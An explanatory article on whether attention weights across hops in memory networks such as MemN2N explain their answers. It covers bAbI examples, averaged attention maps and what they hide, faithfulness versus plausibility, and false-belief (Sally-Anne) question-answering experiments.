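# Attention across hops as an explanation of a question-answering model's answers

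## What do the attention weights at each hop record?

Question answering is a standard test for language-processing models, in which a model receives a text and answers a question about it. Some models store the text in memory slots, usually one sentence per slot, and read the slots several times before answering. Each reading is called a hop. At each hop, the model blends all the stored sentences in proportions called attention weights, which it computes anew for every question. Each slot gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights within a hop add up to 1.

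An attention map shows the weights in a grid, with hops along one axis and sentences along the other. These maps take almost no effort to produce and often look sensible, so researchers have used them to explain models' answers, either for single examples or averaged over many. Since about 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether the maps can explain answers, and much of the disagreement is about what a weight is.

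### Stories with labelled facts

The best place to see this is in the bAbI tasks, 20 sets of artificial questions introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015). A small simulation, built like a text adventure game, moves people and objects between rooms, and a simple grammar turns the events into sentences such as "Mary travelled to the office." The vocabulary has about 150 words, and a typical task has four people, six places and three objects. Since the simulation keeps track of where everything is, the right answer to "Where is Mary?" is always known. Most answers are a single word, so they can be scored as right or wrong. Each task tests one skill, such as counting or simple negation, with 1,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing.

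For every question, the dataset also marks the supporting facts, which are the sentences someone would need in order to answer it. Task 1 questions need one supporting fact and task 2 questions need two. For example, to say where the football is, a reader has to combine "John picked up the football" with a sentence about where John is. Task 3 questions, such as "Where was the apple before the kitchen?", need three. The rest of the story is distraction. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) counts an average of 6 sentences per story in task 1, about 16 in task 2 and about 52 in task 3.

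Researchers can use the marks in training to show the model which sentences matter, or they can withhold them and train on questions and answers alone. If the marks are withheld, researchers can later compare the attention weights with an independent list of relevant sentences, which real documents seldom have. The tasks are still used as a controlled test, though *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) notes that the small vocabulary that makes them good for systematic evaluation may also limit how far results generalise.

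### How a memory network reads a story

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) introduced the model, usually called MemN2N, whose attention maps became the standard example. Earlier memory networks, which Weston and colleagues tested on bAbI, picked the single best-matching sentence at each hop and needed the supporting facts during training. That hard choice blocks backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, which works out how a small change in each parameter would change the error. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced it with a weighted blend of the sentences, which changes smoothly, so they could train the whole network from answers alone.

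The network first turns each sentence *i* into two vectors, or lists of numbers: mᵢ, which is used for matching, and cᵢ, which carries the content that the network reads out. In the simplest version, each is the sum of learned vectors for the words in the sentence. A better version scales each word's vector according to its place in the sentence, so that "The office is north of the bedroom" and "The bedroom is north of the office" give different vectors. It also adds a learned vector for the sentence's distance from the question, because the order of events matters in a story about people walking from room to room. The question also becomes a vector, u.

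The network then compares the question with each sentence by taking the inner product u·mᵢ, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called the softmax turns these scores into weights:

pᵢ = exp(u·mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u·mⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the attention weight of sentence *i*. The result of the hop is the weighted sum of the content vectors:

o = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ

Adding this result to the old query gives the query for the next hop:

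uᵏ⁺¹ = uᵏ + oᵏ

After the last hop, K, the network multiplies the final query by a learned matrix W and applies another softmax, this time over the words of the vocabulary:

â = softmax(W uᴷ⁺¹)

The word with the highest probability is the answer.

An attention weight records how well a sentence matches the current query relative to the other sentences. The ratio of two weights, pᵢ/pⱼ, equals exp(u·mᵢ − u·mⱼ), so adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. A weight of 0.9 therefore means that a sentence matched the query much better than the others did, though all of them may have matched poorly. The weights at each hop must also add up to 1, even if the story contains nothing more worth finding.

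The weight also comes from mᵢ alone, but the sum uses cᵢ. The weight doesn't reflect how large cᵢ is or whether it pushes the answer in any direction, so a heavily attended sentence can have little effect, as a later section examines.

Applying the update rule three times gives u⁴ = u¹ + o¹ + o² + o³, so the answer layer receives the question plus the results of all three hops. The first hop affects the answer directly, as a term in this sum, and indirectly, by changing what the second and third hops match. An attention map doesn't separate these two effects, because it shows one number for both.

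Training uses only the mismatch between the predicted and true answers, not the supporting facts. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that results on some tasks varied widely with the random starting values, so they trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. A published map therefore shows the attention weights from only one of the ten runs, and the weights in the other nine could well have been different.

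### Where is the milk?

One of the maps Sukhbaatar and colleagues printed comes from task 2. The question is "Where is the milk?" and the network correctly answers "hallway".

| | John dropped the milk. | John took the milk there. (supporting fact) | Sandra went back to the bathroom. | John moved to the hallway. (supporting fact) | Mary went back to the bedroom. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
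| Hop 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hop 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The weights in this table look like a train of thought. The question mentions milk but not John. At the first hop, most of the weight goes to the sentence in which John takes the milk. That hop adds information about John to the query, and by the third hop all the weight is on the sentence about where John went. A person would work it out in the same order. The equations also allow for this chain, since the query at hop 3 contains whatever the earlier hops retrieved. Nobody had labeled the two relevant sentences for the network. Sukhbaatar and colleagues concluded that it "successfully learns to focus on the correct supporting sentences."

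The paper's induction example is, if anything, clearer. The largest weight is on "Greg is a frog" (0.76) at the first hop, "Brian is a frog" (0.98) at the second, and "Brian is yellow" (1.00) at the third, which is the order in which a person would use these sentences to infer Greg's colour.

Some details fit this account less well. The milk question needs two facts but the network has three hops, and the second hop returns to the sentence that the first attended to. This may strengthen the trace of John in the query, or it may be a spare hop that does nothing. In a task 1 example ("Where is John?"), the weights on the one supporting fact are 0.60, 0.98 and 0.96, so the hops there look more like a repeated lookup than successive steps. In a negation example, the second hop puts 0.99 on "Sandra is in the garden", which the dataset does not mark as a supporting fact, before the third puts 1.00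 on "Sandra is not in the garden." The network still answers correctly. In an example about the sizes of boxes and suitcases, the weights printed for the first hop add up to only 0.21, so most of that hop's weight fell on slots the figure leaves out.

Adding up the weights over the hops would also mislead. "John took the milk there" has a total weight of 1.88 and "John moved to the hallway" has 1.00, but only the second sentence contains the word "hallway". The last hop matters especially here because, in the version of MemN2N used for most of the bAbI experiments, the answer matrix W is the same set of word vectors that the last hop uses for its content. The words of a sentence read at hop 3 therefore affect the output unusually directly.

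The zeros in the table are in some ways more informative than the large numbers. In MemN2N, a sentence's content can reach the answer only through the weighted sums, and each sentence's vectors contain only its own words and position. So if "Mary went back to the bedroom" has a weight near zero at every hop, almost none of its content reached the answer. A high weight shows that a sentence's content went into the sum, but not whether the answer would have been different without it.

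### Do more hops help?

If the hops chain facts together, a network with only one hop should fail at tasks that need two facts. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hops jointly on all 20 tasks, with 1,000 training questions per task. The error rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Task | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 20 tasks | 25.8 | 15.6 | 13.3 |
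| 1: one supporting fact | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 2: two supporting facts | 62.0 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 76.9 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| 5: three-argument relations | 11.0 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| 16: basic induction | 47.4 | 51.3 | 3.5 |

The results on task 2 match the chaining account's prediction. One hop is enough when a question needs one fact but does very badly when it needs two, and a second hop removes most of the error. Task 3 fits the account less well, because it needs a third fact but a third hop brings no gain. On task 5, where a single sentence usually holds the answer, extra hops slightly increase the error. The large fall in error on task 16 needs some caution, because training on that task easily gets stuck. Another three-hop network, which shared its parameters between hops in a different way, had an error of 51.0%.

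This is good evidence that hops help, but much weaker evidence about any particular attention map. The networks compared were trained separately, and those with more hops also have more parameters and do more computation. A network could benefit from a second hop without using it the way its weights suggest. The three-hop network also produces an attention map for each of the 14% of task 2 questions it gets wrong.

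The benefit of several hops also does not carry over to every kind of text. In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) tested MemN2N on 20-sentence passages from children's books, where the model had to supply a word missing from the next sentence. In early experiments, several hops helped only when each memory slot held a single word, not when it held a whole sentence, as in bAbI. Hill and colleagues nevertheless described each hop as returning a "supporting memory", which suggests one relevant item, although the formula gives a blend of all of them.

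### From illustration to explanation

Researchers soon presented maps like these as a view of the model's reasoning. *Ask, Attend and Answer* (Xu and Saenko, 2015) adapted MemN2N to questions about photographs, using memory slots that hold features of different regions of the image. The first hop compares each word of the question with each region. The second hop selects regions again, using the whole question and what the first hop gathered. Adding the second hop raised accuracy from 36.0% to 40.1% on a dataset of indoor scenes and from 56.6% to 58.0% on a larger, more varied one, where a third hop did not improve it further. Xu and Saenko considered it a major advantage that one could "visualize the inference process" by looking at the weights.

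Besides looking at the attention maps, they ran an experiment in which they placed a red square at the top, bottom, left or right of a white image and asked whether there was a red square in one of those positions. The one-hop version of their model answered every test question correctly. A baseline that amounts to the same model with equal weights everywhere got about 75%, the score from always answering "no". So on this task the model needs attention that varies over the image. However, the baseline was trained separately, and we can learn little from the result about the map for any one image.

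Xu and Saenko infer two rules from the attention maps: look at the position named in the question and check for a square, or find the square and check whether the question names its position. Both rules always give the right answer, so accuracy cannot distinguish them, and the evidence that the model follows either one comes from the maps. The maps are more useful in a harder version of the task, with the square placed next to a cat, because they suggest a specific kind of failure that can be checked. The model scored 96% on this version, and its mistakes came mainly in images with more than one cat, where it may have attended to the wrong one.

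Attention maps can quickly persuade people, as a later example shows. In *Question-Aware Memory Network for Multi-hop Question Answering in Human-Robot Interaction*, Li, Alazab and colleagues (2021) built QA2MN, a model that answers questions from a database of facts. They included a heat map for a question about the religious belief of the father of the mother of Archduke Johann of Austria. The weights move from "mother" to "father" to "religious belief" over three hops, and Li and colleagues wrote that the model focuses on the correct position "as human do."

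However, the heat map shows only the weights over the words of the question. At each hop, QA2MN also computes weights over the facts in its memory, which the map omits. Those weights would show whether the model found Maria Louisa of Spain, then Charles III, then Catholicism. The question also mentions mother, father and religious belief in that order, so a model whose attention moved from left to right regardless of meaning would produce much the same map.

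Li and colleagues attributed the model's improvement mainly to this attention to the question. On the three-step questions in the example's dataset, removing this mechanism lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 90.2%, while removing the pre-training of the fact vectors lowered it to 88.9%. The mechanism does seem to contribute, but less than the heat map suggests.

### Causal use, faithfulness and plausibility

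A model makes causal use of an item if changing the item, or the attention to it, changes the answer. Finding out whether the network needed the sentences it attended to in the milk story therefore requires making such changes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes these interventions as the ordinary way of studying mechanisms in the life sciences, where researchers alter one part at a time to see what it contributed. Here, one could delete "John took the milk there" and run the network again. If the answer stayed "hallway", perhaps because the network had fallen back on the last place John went, then the network did not need the first step of the apparent chain for that answer, whatever that step's attention weight.

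An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's answer is wrong.

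The milk map is plausible and agrees with the supporting facts, but those facts are human labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to judge faithfulness. The labels record what a model ought to use. A model that reaches its answers by a strange shortcut also has a faithful explanation, which would disagree with the labels. The advice seems right as a rule for evaluation, though a little strict for MemN2N, where near-zero weights do rule sentences out. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered and testing it, for instance by erasing the parts it ranks highest. Reading a map as a ranking also assumes that the parts contribute independently. If the chaining account is correct, the parts of the milk story do not, because the sentence about the hallway is useful because another sentence says that John has the milk.

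Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies what it explains. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Measuring that is still difficult. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models.

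Interventions also have problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that when researchers disable one part of a network, later parts can partly make up for the loss, so the change in the answer reflects both the loss and the response of the other parts. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can change the attention in a deep network while keeping everything else the same.

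In MemN2N, overwriting the weights at hop 1 changes o¹, which changes the query for hop 2 and therefore the weights at hops 2 and 3. A researcher can let those later weights change, which measures the first hop's total effect on the answer, or hold them at their old values, which measures only its direct contribution to the final sum. The two measurements can give different results for the same sentence.

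## How are attention maps averaged by task and question type, and what does the average hide?

An attention map for one question about one story can mislead because someone chose that story. Researchers can avoid this by running the network on every test question of a given kind and averaging each weight. Because stories contain different sentences, they must first decide which sentences correspond across stories.

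### How to make an averaged map

Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, made maps of this kind for a MemN2N that answered questions about what people in a story believe (the next section covers their findings). Their dataset has three tasks, each with its own kind of story, and four question types, which gives 12 groups of examples. In general form, the procedure is:

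1. Train the network and choose one trained copy of it.
2. Sort the test examples into groups, one for each pair of task *t* and question type *q*.
3. In every story, label the sentences by role, such as "someone puts the milk somewhere" or "Sally leaves the room".
4. Run the network on each example and record, at every hop, the weight of the slot that holds each role.
5. Within each group, take the mean for every pair of hop and role.

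As a formula, the averaged weight of role *r* at hop *k* in the group (*t*, *q*) is

A(k, r; t, q) = (1/N) Σₙ pₙ(k, s(n, r))

Here N is the number of examples in the group, s(n, r) is the slot that holds role *r* in example *n*, and pₙ(k, i) is the attention weight of slot *i* at hop *k* in that example. If the roles cover every slot exactly once, the averaged weights of a hop still add up to 1.

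Labelling the roles is easy when the stories come from a template. The events follow a fixed order and only the names, objects and rooms change, so the third sentence has the same role in every story and the slot number can serve as the role label.

Inserted sentences make averages by slot number misleading. Burns and colleagues trained their network on clean stories but tested it on stories with noise sentences at random positions. Suppose a network always puts a weight of 1.00 on the sentence about Sally leaving, and noise pushes this sentence from slot 3 to slot 4 in half the stories. Averaging by slot number gives slots 3 and 4 a weight of 0.50 each, a pattern that occurs in none of the stories. A researcher who knows where the noise was inserted can follow the sentence to its new slot, though the sentence's vectors change slightly if its distance from the question changes.

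Ordinary text has no template, so researchers have to use coarser roles. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) groups words by part of speech. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) divides each prompt into labelled sections, such as the question, the answer options and each document. These averages are valid, but a column for "nouns" or "document 3" mixes items that serve quite different functions in different examples.

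Detailed annotation can supply better roles, even for photographs. *AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of questions about images that lists the objects in each image and the steps needed to reach the answer. For a question about the bag to the left of the girl in jeans, the steps lead from the jeans to the girl to the bag. *AiR* plots a model's successive readings of the image against these steps in heat maps, which are close to a map of hops against roles. The heat maps showed three model designs that did not follow the steps in order. In one, which stacks several readings, the first reading already focused on the objects of the fourth step, and the later ones added little. The other two favoured the objects of the third or fourth step at every reading.

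### The Penn Treebank and Text8 maps

Averaged attention maps date back to the paper that introduced MemN2N. Besides testing the network on bAbI, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained it as a language model, which predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Each memory slot then holds one word, and because there is no question, the query always starts as the same constant vector. They used the Penn Treebank, which has about a million words of newspaper English, and Text8, which is the first 100 million characters of a copy of Wikipedia.

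For each collection, the attention map shows the weight that a six-hop network gives each memory position, averaged over the whole test set. The examples form a single group because they all pose the same task, and a word's role is just its distance from the word to be predicted. Each row is rescaled for clarity so that its largest value is 1.

Some hops in these maps concentrate on the most recent words, while others spread over the entire memory, and the two kinds tend to alternate. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared this to older language models that combine an n-gram model, which predicts from only the last few words, with a cache that makes recently used words more likely. They also noticed that the average weight of the broad hops stayed roughly the same across the whole memory instead of fading with distance, and suggested that this might be why the network predicted text better.

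The rescaling removes the absolute size of the weights. In a memory of 100 words, a hop that spreads its attention evenly gives each word 0.01, and after rescaling every cell in its row is 1. A hop that gives the latest word 0.90 and shares the rest evenly has one cell at 1 and 99 cells at about 0.001. A cell at 1 therefore stands for 0.01 in the first row and 0.90 in the second, so readers can compare brightness only within a row. A reader with exact numbers for every slot could undo the rescaling by dividing each value by its row's total, but nobody can do that reliably from shades of grey. The claim about alternating hops still holds, since it depends only on the shape of each row.

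The averaging is a bigger problem for the comparison with a cache, because two different kinds of hop could produce the same flat row. One spreads its weight evenly at every prediction, giving a rough summary of what the text is about. The other focuses sharply on one word at each prediction, but at a different distance each time.

*Recurrent Memory Networks for Language Modeling* (Tran, Bisazza and Monz, 2016) describes a model that combines a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the text, with a one-hop memory of the last 15 words. On average, the weight was highest on the latest word and fell steadily with distance. The paper also plots the weights for 100 randomly chosen words. Many predictions had most of their weight near the latest word, some had noticeable weight on distant words, and many had almost even weights. The steady decline in the average doesn't describe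 the last two patterns.

They also split the average by the grammatical relation between the attended word and the predicted one, which is much like splitting it by question type. The German verb *abhängen* ("to depend") can separate, with *hängt* early in a sentence and *ab* at the end. When the model had to predict *ab*, it put high weight on *hängt*, seven words back. The averages for separable verbs also had more weight at long distances than the average over all words, which had hidden this pattern.

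Attention to distant words may improve a model's predictions only slightly, even when those words get real weight. In *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*, Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) averaged attention by position over a Wikipedia test set for four models. Three of them attended to older words more often than the model of Tran and colleagues did. However, widening the best model's memory from 1 position to 15 only lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 76.1 to 75.8. A simpler model that replaced attention with a fixed combination of recent outputs reached 75.9.

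This weakens the cache interpretation but doesn't refute it. The models of Daniluk and colleagues also contained a recurrent network, which could carry older information forward without attention, whereas MemN2N had no such route. Distant words probably helped MemN2N a little. When its memory was enlarged from 25 words to 150 in the six-hop version, perplexity fell from 118 to 114 on the Penn Treebank and from 163 to 154 on Text8, though a 50-word memory did worse on Text8 than a 25-word one. The evidence for the alternation comes from two trained networks, one the best of ten runs and the other the only run Sukhbaatar and colleagues had time for.

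### Averages over examples, hops and training runs

"Average attention" can mean at least three things, and papers don't always make clear which one they use. The maps above show attention averaged over examples but not over hops.

Averaging over hops instead gives one number per sentence for a single question. *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (2019) does this for a three-hop model and treats a fact's mean weight as its average relevance to the reasoning (a later section covers how well this score does in tests). In the milk story, the score is 0.63 for "John took the milk there" and 0.33 for "John moved to the hallway", so it understates the hallway sentence, which names the answer, just as the totals over hops did. The average also loses the order of the hops, so a network that attended to the hallway sentence first and the milk sentence afterwards would get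 the same two scores.

Averaging over training runs combines networks that started from different random values, and their hops may not correspond. One network might use hop 1 to find the person holding the milk, while another might do this at hop 2, after a first hop that contributes nothing. Their average would show the same step at both hops, but weakly. It is safer to print the maps side by side or report how much they differ.

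Attention maps may differ a lot between copies of a model trained with different random seeds. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers ten times, changing only the seed. Accuracy was fairly steady (on film reviews, for instance, it averaged 89.8% with a standard deviation of 0.79 points), but on average 40–60% of the most important items in the explanations changed from one seed to another. In one example, two copies of a model classified a sentence correctly and confidently while attending to completely different words. These classifiers had a single attention step, so the figure may not carry over to memory networks, but there is no obvious reason to expect several hops to be more stable.

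Burns and colleagues, like Sukhbaatar and colleagues, kept only the best of ten runs. That is reasonable for studying how one successful network behaves, but it is a poor basis for claims about memory networks in general. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) is more careful, repeating its analysis of attention on nine versions of a small language model trained from different seeds.

### What a mean of 0.5 can hide

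Even with one network and perfectly aligned stories, the mean over examples discards most of what the individual maps contain. Suppose a hop chooses between two sentences:

| | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the examples | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The other half | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean of these examples | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean if every example has even weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the split case, the network attends strongly to one sentence in every story, and the interesting question is what determines which one. In the even case, it attends equally to the sentences in every story. Both cases produce the same averaged map, but reporting the standard deviation of each weight shows the difference, since it is 0.4 in the split case and 0 in the even case. Vig and Belinkov used a similar measure, based on how far the weights lie from their mean, to distinguish attention that depends on a sentence's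 content from attention that depends only on position.

In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) found this behavior in real transformers that answer questions about images. A transformer runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side in each layer. For each head and question, the researchers counted how many items it took to reach 90% of the total weight. Some heads, which they called "bimorph", focused sharply for some questions and spread their weight almost evenly for others. The same count separates the two cases in the table, since reaching 90% takes one sentence in every split example and two in every even one.

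They then grouped the questions by 54 functions, such as filtering by colour or verifying size. When the question asked the model to choose a colour, several heads that were bimorph over all questions became either focused or evenly spread. Grouping by question type therefore removed a mixture that was hidden in the overall figures. Grouping won't always do this, so it helps that they plotted whole distributions for some heads as well as medians.

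Nguyen and Okatani (2018), in *Improved Fusion of Visual and Language Representations by Dense Symmetric Co-Attention*, reported the mean and standard deviation of attention weights for 55 types of question about images. The weights are spread over four layers of an image-recognition network, from simple visual features to complex ones, so they can be averaged across examples without first being aligned. The lowest layer had appreciable weight only for yes/no questions, and the third tended to have large weights for questions about colour or the presence of objects. Specific types such as "what color" had smaller standard deviations than vague ones such as "is the woman". In this model the weights depend on the question alone, so the spread within a type comes only from differences in wording.

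When a map has several hops, averaging also hides whether the attention at one hop occurs in the same stories as the attention at another, and the spread of each cell doesn't show this either. Suppose the mean weight is 0.5 on the first supporting fact at hop 1 and 0.5 on the second at hop 3. The network might attend to both facts, in order, in half the stories. It might instead attend to only the first fact in half the stories and only the second in the other half, so that no story contains both steps. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to count the stories in which both steps occur.

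Mean weights close to 0 or 1 are much safer to interpret than means in between. If the mean weight is 0.98, the weights fall short of 1 by 0.02 on average. An example with a weight of 0.5 or less falls short by at least 0.5, so at most 4% of the examples can have weights that low. The same argument works near 0, so an averaged map is most trustworthy in its brightest and darkest cells, provided that nobody has rescaled the rows.

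### Missing sentences and wrong answers

Burns and colleagues displayed only the slots with relevant sentences. This makes the figure readable, but each test story combines four tasks and has a single question at the end, so the figure leaves out much of the memory. A row showing 0.20 and 0.10 looks like a two-to-one preference, but the hop could also have 0.70 of its attention on sentences that aren't shown. One extra column for all other sentences would show how much attention is missing. Vig and Belinkov also excluded some attention, to the first word of each sentence, because they considered it uninformative, but they reported that it made up 57% of the total on average.

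Averaging correct and incorrect answers together also hides whether attention differs between them. On task 2, the three-hop network got 14% of the questions wrong. If the sentence naming the answer had a weight of 1.00 at the last hop for every right answer and 0.10 for every wrong one, the mean would be 0.87, which looks like reliable attention to the correct fact and doesn't show why the network fails. The mean would be the same if the weight were 0.87 in both groups, but the errors would then need a different explanation. Separate maps for right and wrong answers would distinguish these cases, although the map for wrong answers would rest on only about 140 of the 1,000 test questions.

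Chen and colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 people answering questions about images and compared where they looked when they answered correctly and incorrectly. About 78% of the answers were correct. When all the fixations were pooled by position in the image, the maps for right and wrong answers were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997. The two groups of answers differed in how strongly people looked at the objects each step required. For steps that read off an attribute, such as an object's colour, the score was 4.17 for correct answers and 2.03 for incorrect ones. The score for all answers combined was 3.95, close to the score for correct answers because those were more common.

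The near-perfect correlation is partly due to a tendency to look towards the middle of a picture, which can also make unrelated maps seem to agree. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016) compared people's attention with that of image-question models. Maps of what stands out in an image regardless of the question had a rank correlation of 0.49 with people's attention, against 0.26 for the most accurate model. Once the comparison controlled for this centre bias, the question-independent maps matched people's attention poorly. On stories, a model may have a similar tendency to attend to the latest sentences. Subtracting the average over all question types from the average for one type would remove whatever part of that tendency the types share.

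## What did averaged maps show about a memory network's answers to belief questions?

Burns and colleagues made their averaged maps to explain why a memory network could answer questions about what one person thinks another believes, which young children find hard, but failed on simpler questions about where someone will look for the milk. From the maps, they concluded that the network was sorting stories into types rather than keeping track of who believes what.

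### The Sally-Anne test

The stories come from a child psychology experiment that Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published in 1985. A child watches two characters, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and while she is away Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move, but most three-year-olds say the box. Psychologists call the missing ability theory of mind, which means understanding that other people have their own beliefs, including wrong ones.

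The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. These control questions help identify children who said "basket" by luck.

Sally's mistake about the marble is a first-order false belief because it is about the world. A second-order belief is about someone else's belief. Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer tested children on these in 1985 with a story about an ice-cream van. John and Mary see the van in the park, and Mary goes home. The ice-cream man tells John that he is moving to the church, then meets Mary on the way and tells her too. John doesn't know they met, so he thinks Mary will go to the park for her ice cream. Children can answer such questions at about six or seven, a few years after they pass the Sally-Anne test.

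### A memory for each character

In *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) gave MemN2N written versions of the Sally-Anne test. In each story, Sally puts the milk somewhere and Anne moves it. Sally sees the move in the true-belief stories but is out of the kitchen in the false-belief stories. Both kinds end with the question "Where did Sally search for the milk?" The researchers trained networks on 15 mixtures of stories to see which kinds of training prepared them for the test.

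One mixture shows how a network can pass a false-belief test without reasoning about beliefs. The training stories stated Sally's belief outright, as in "Sally believes the milk is in the pantry", and the network seems to have learned to find the sentence that mentions both Sally and a container. In the test stories, that sentence was "Sally placed the milk in the pantry." This rule gives the right answer if Sally didn't see the milk being moved and the wrong one if she did. The network therefore passed the false-belief test and failed the true-belief test, the reverse of what three-year-olds do.

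Even when the training stories had the same form as the test stories, half with true beliefs and half with false ones, median accuracy was only about 55% on both tests.

Grant and colleagues then built a multiple-observer model, which has one memory for each character and one for the full story. They told the model which sentences each character witnesses, so it didn't have to work this out. The model reads each memory with ordinary attention, which gives one result, oⱼ, for each observer *j*. It then applies attention again, this time to the observers:

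rⱼ = exp(u·oⱼ) / Σₙ exp(u·oₙ)

â = f(u + Σⱼ rⱼoⱼ)

Here u is the question vector, rⱼ is the attention weight of observer *j*'s memory, and f turns the final vector into an answer. Accuracy rose for every group of training stories and was nearly perfect on both tests with the most varied group.

In the false-belief stories, the model attended mostly to Sally's memory, the relevant one for a question about Sally. In the true-belief stories, it attended to all the memories about equally. If everyone sees everything, the memories are identical and produce identical results, so the softmax has to give them equal weights even if the model tracks whose belief matters. Other weights would have led to the same answer, since any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector.

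### Three stories and twelve answers

A network can get a single question right through a lucky rule, as the pantry example shows. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, therefore added the control questions and a second-order question, along with a third type of story. The three types share most of their sentences:

| Sentence | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
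|---|---|---|---|
| Anne entered the kitchen. | yes | yes | yes |
| Sally entered the kitchen. | yes | yes | yes |
| The milk is in the fridge. | yes | yes | yes |
| Sally exited the kitchen. | – | yes | yes |
| Anne moved the milk to the pantry. | yes | yes | yes |
| Anne exited the kitchen. | – | – | yes |
| Sally entered the kitchen. | – | – | yes |

All containers in these stories are transparent, so anyone who enters the kitchen sees where the milk is. In the third type, Sally comes back and sees the milk in the pantry. Anne has already left, so she still thinks Sally expects to find it in the fridge.

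With four questions about each type of story, there are 12 correct answers:

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: "Where was the milk at the beginning?" | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: "Where is the milk really?" | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order: "Where will Sally look for the milk?" | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order: "Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk?" | pantry | fridge | fridge |

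Burns and colleagues print the second-order question with the names swapped, probably by mistake. In the last story type, Sally left Anne alone with the milk and came back to find it in the pantry, so Sally would expect Anne to look there, not in the fridge.

Nematzadeh and colleagues made an easy version of the dataset, with one story per example, and a hard version that strings several stories together (four per question in the test set).

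On the easy version, MemN2N's median accuracy over many training runs was close to 100% for the memory, reality and second-order questions, but about 50% for the first-order question in the false-belief and second-order false-belief stories. A network that could not tell these two story types apart would score about this low. It would give the same answer in both, which can be right in only one, so its two accuracies would add up to at most 100%.

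The best run answered every question on the easy version correctly, so MemN2N can learn all 12 answers. On the hard version, the best network's overall accuracy was 82.4%, and its accuracy on each combination, in percent, was as follows.

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 94.4 | 94.3 | 92.8 |
| Reality | over 95 | over 95 | over 95 |
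| First-order | 78.2 | 17.3 | 56.4 |
| Second-order | 42.9 | over 95 | over 95 |

In both belief rows, the lowest score is for the story type whose answer differs from the other two. This suggests that the network tended to give the more common answer to each question. On the first-order question, it averaged 51%, which is worse than the 67% it would have scored by always answering with the milk's final location, the correct answer for two of the three story types.

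Confusing the two false-belief types can't be the only problem, since 17.3% and 56.4% add up to only 74%. Some of the wrong answers probably came from other stories in the same example. Nematzadeh and colleagues also tried a memory of 10 sentences instead of 50, which holds at most two full stories. Accuracy on the hardest combination, the first-order question about false-belief stories, rose from 5.1% to 97.5%. The 5.1% evidently comes from a different network than the one in the table. They regarded the gain as artificial, because a short memory makes the hard version much like the easy one. Still, the gain suggests that the extra stories caused most of this failure.

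The recurrent entity network, which updates a running record of each person and object, had nearly the opposite weakness. It passed all the belief questions on the hard version but got only about 75% on the memory question. In the false-belief stories, the fridge is the answer to the memory question and to both belief questions. Someone who knows that Sally will look in the fridge because she last saw the milk there should also know that the milk started there. The phrase "the beginning" in the memory question may be ambiguous when an example contains several stories, but the result is still a reason not to treat correct answers to belief questions as proof that a model tracks beliefs.

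### The maps of Burns and colleagues

Burns and colleagues examined the best three-hop MemN2N on the hard version and added random noise sentences to the test stories. The network succeeded on the second-order question and failed on the first-order one, though they don't report its accuracy on either.

The paper's figure shows the average attention for the two belief questions in each of the three types of story. For the second-order question, the attention differed between story types and went to sentences about people's movements, such as "Sally exited the kitchen." For the first-order question, it was much the same in all three.

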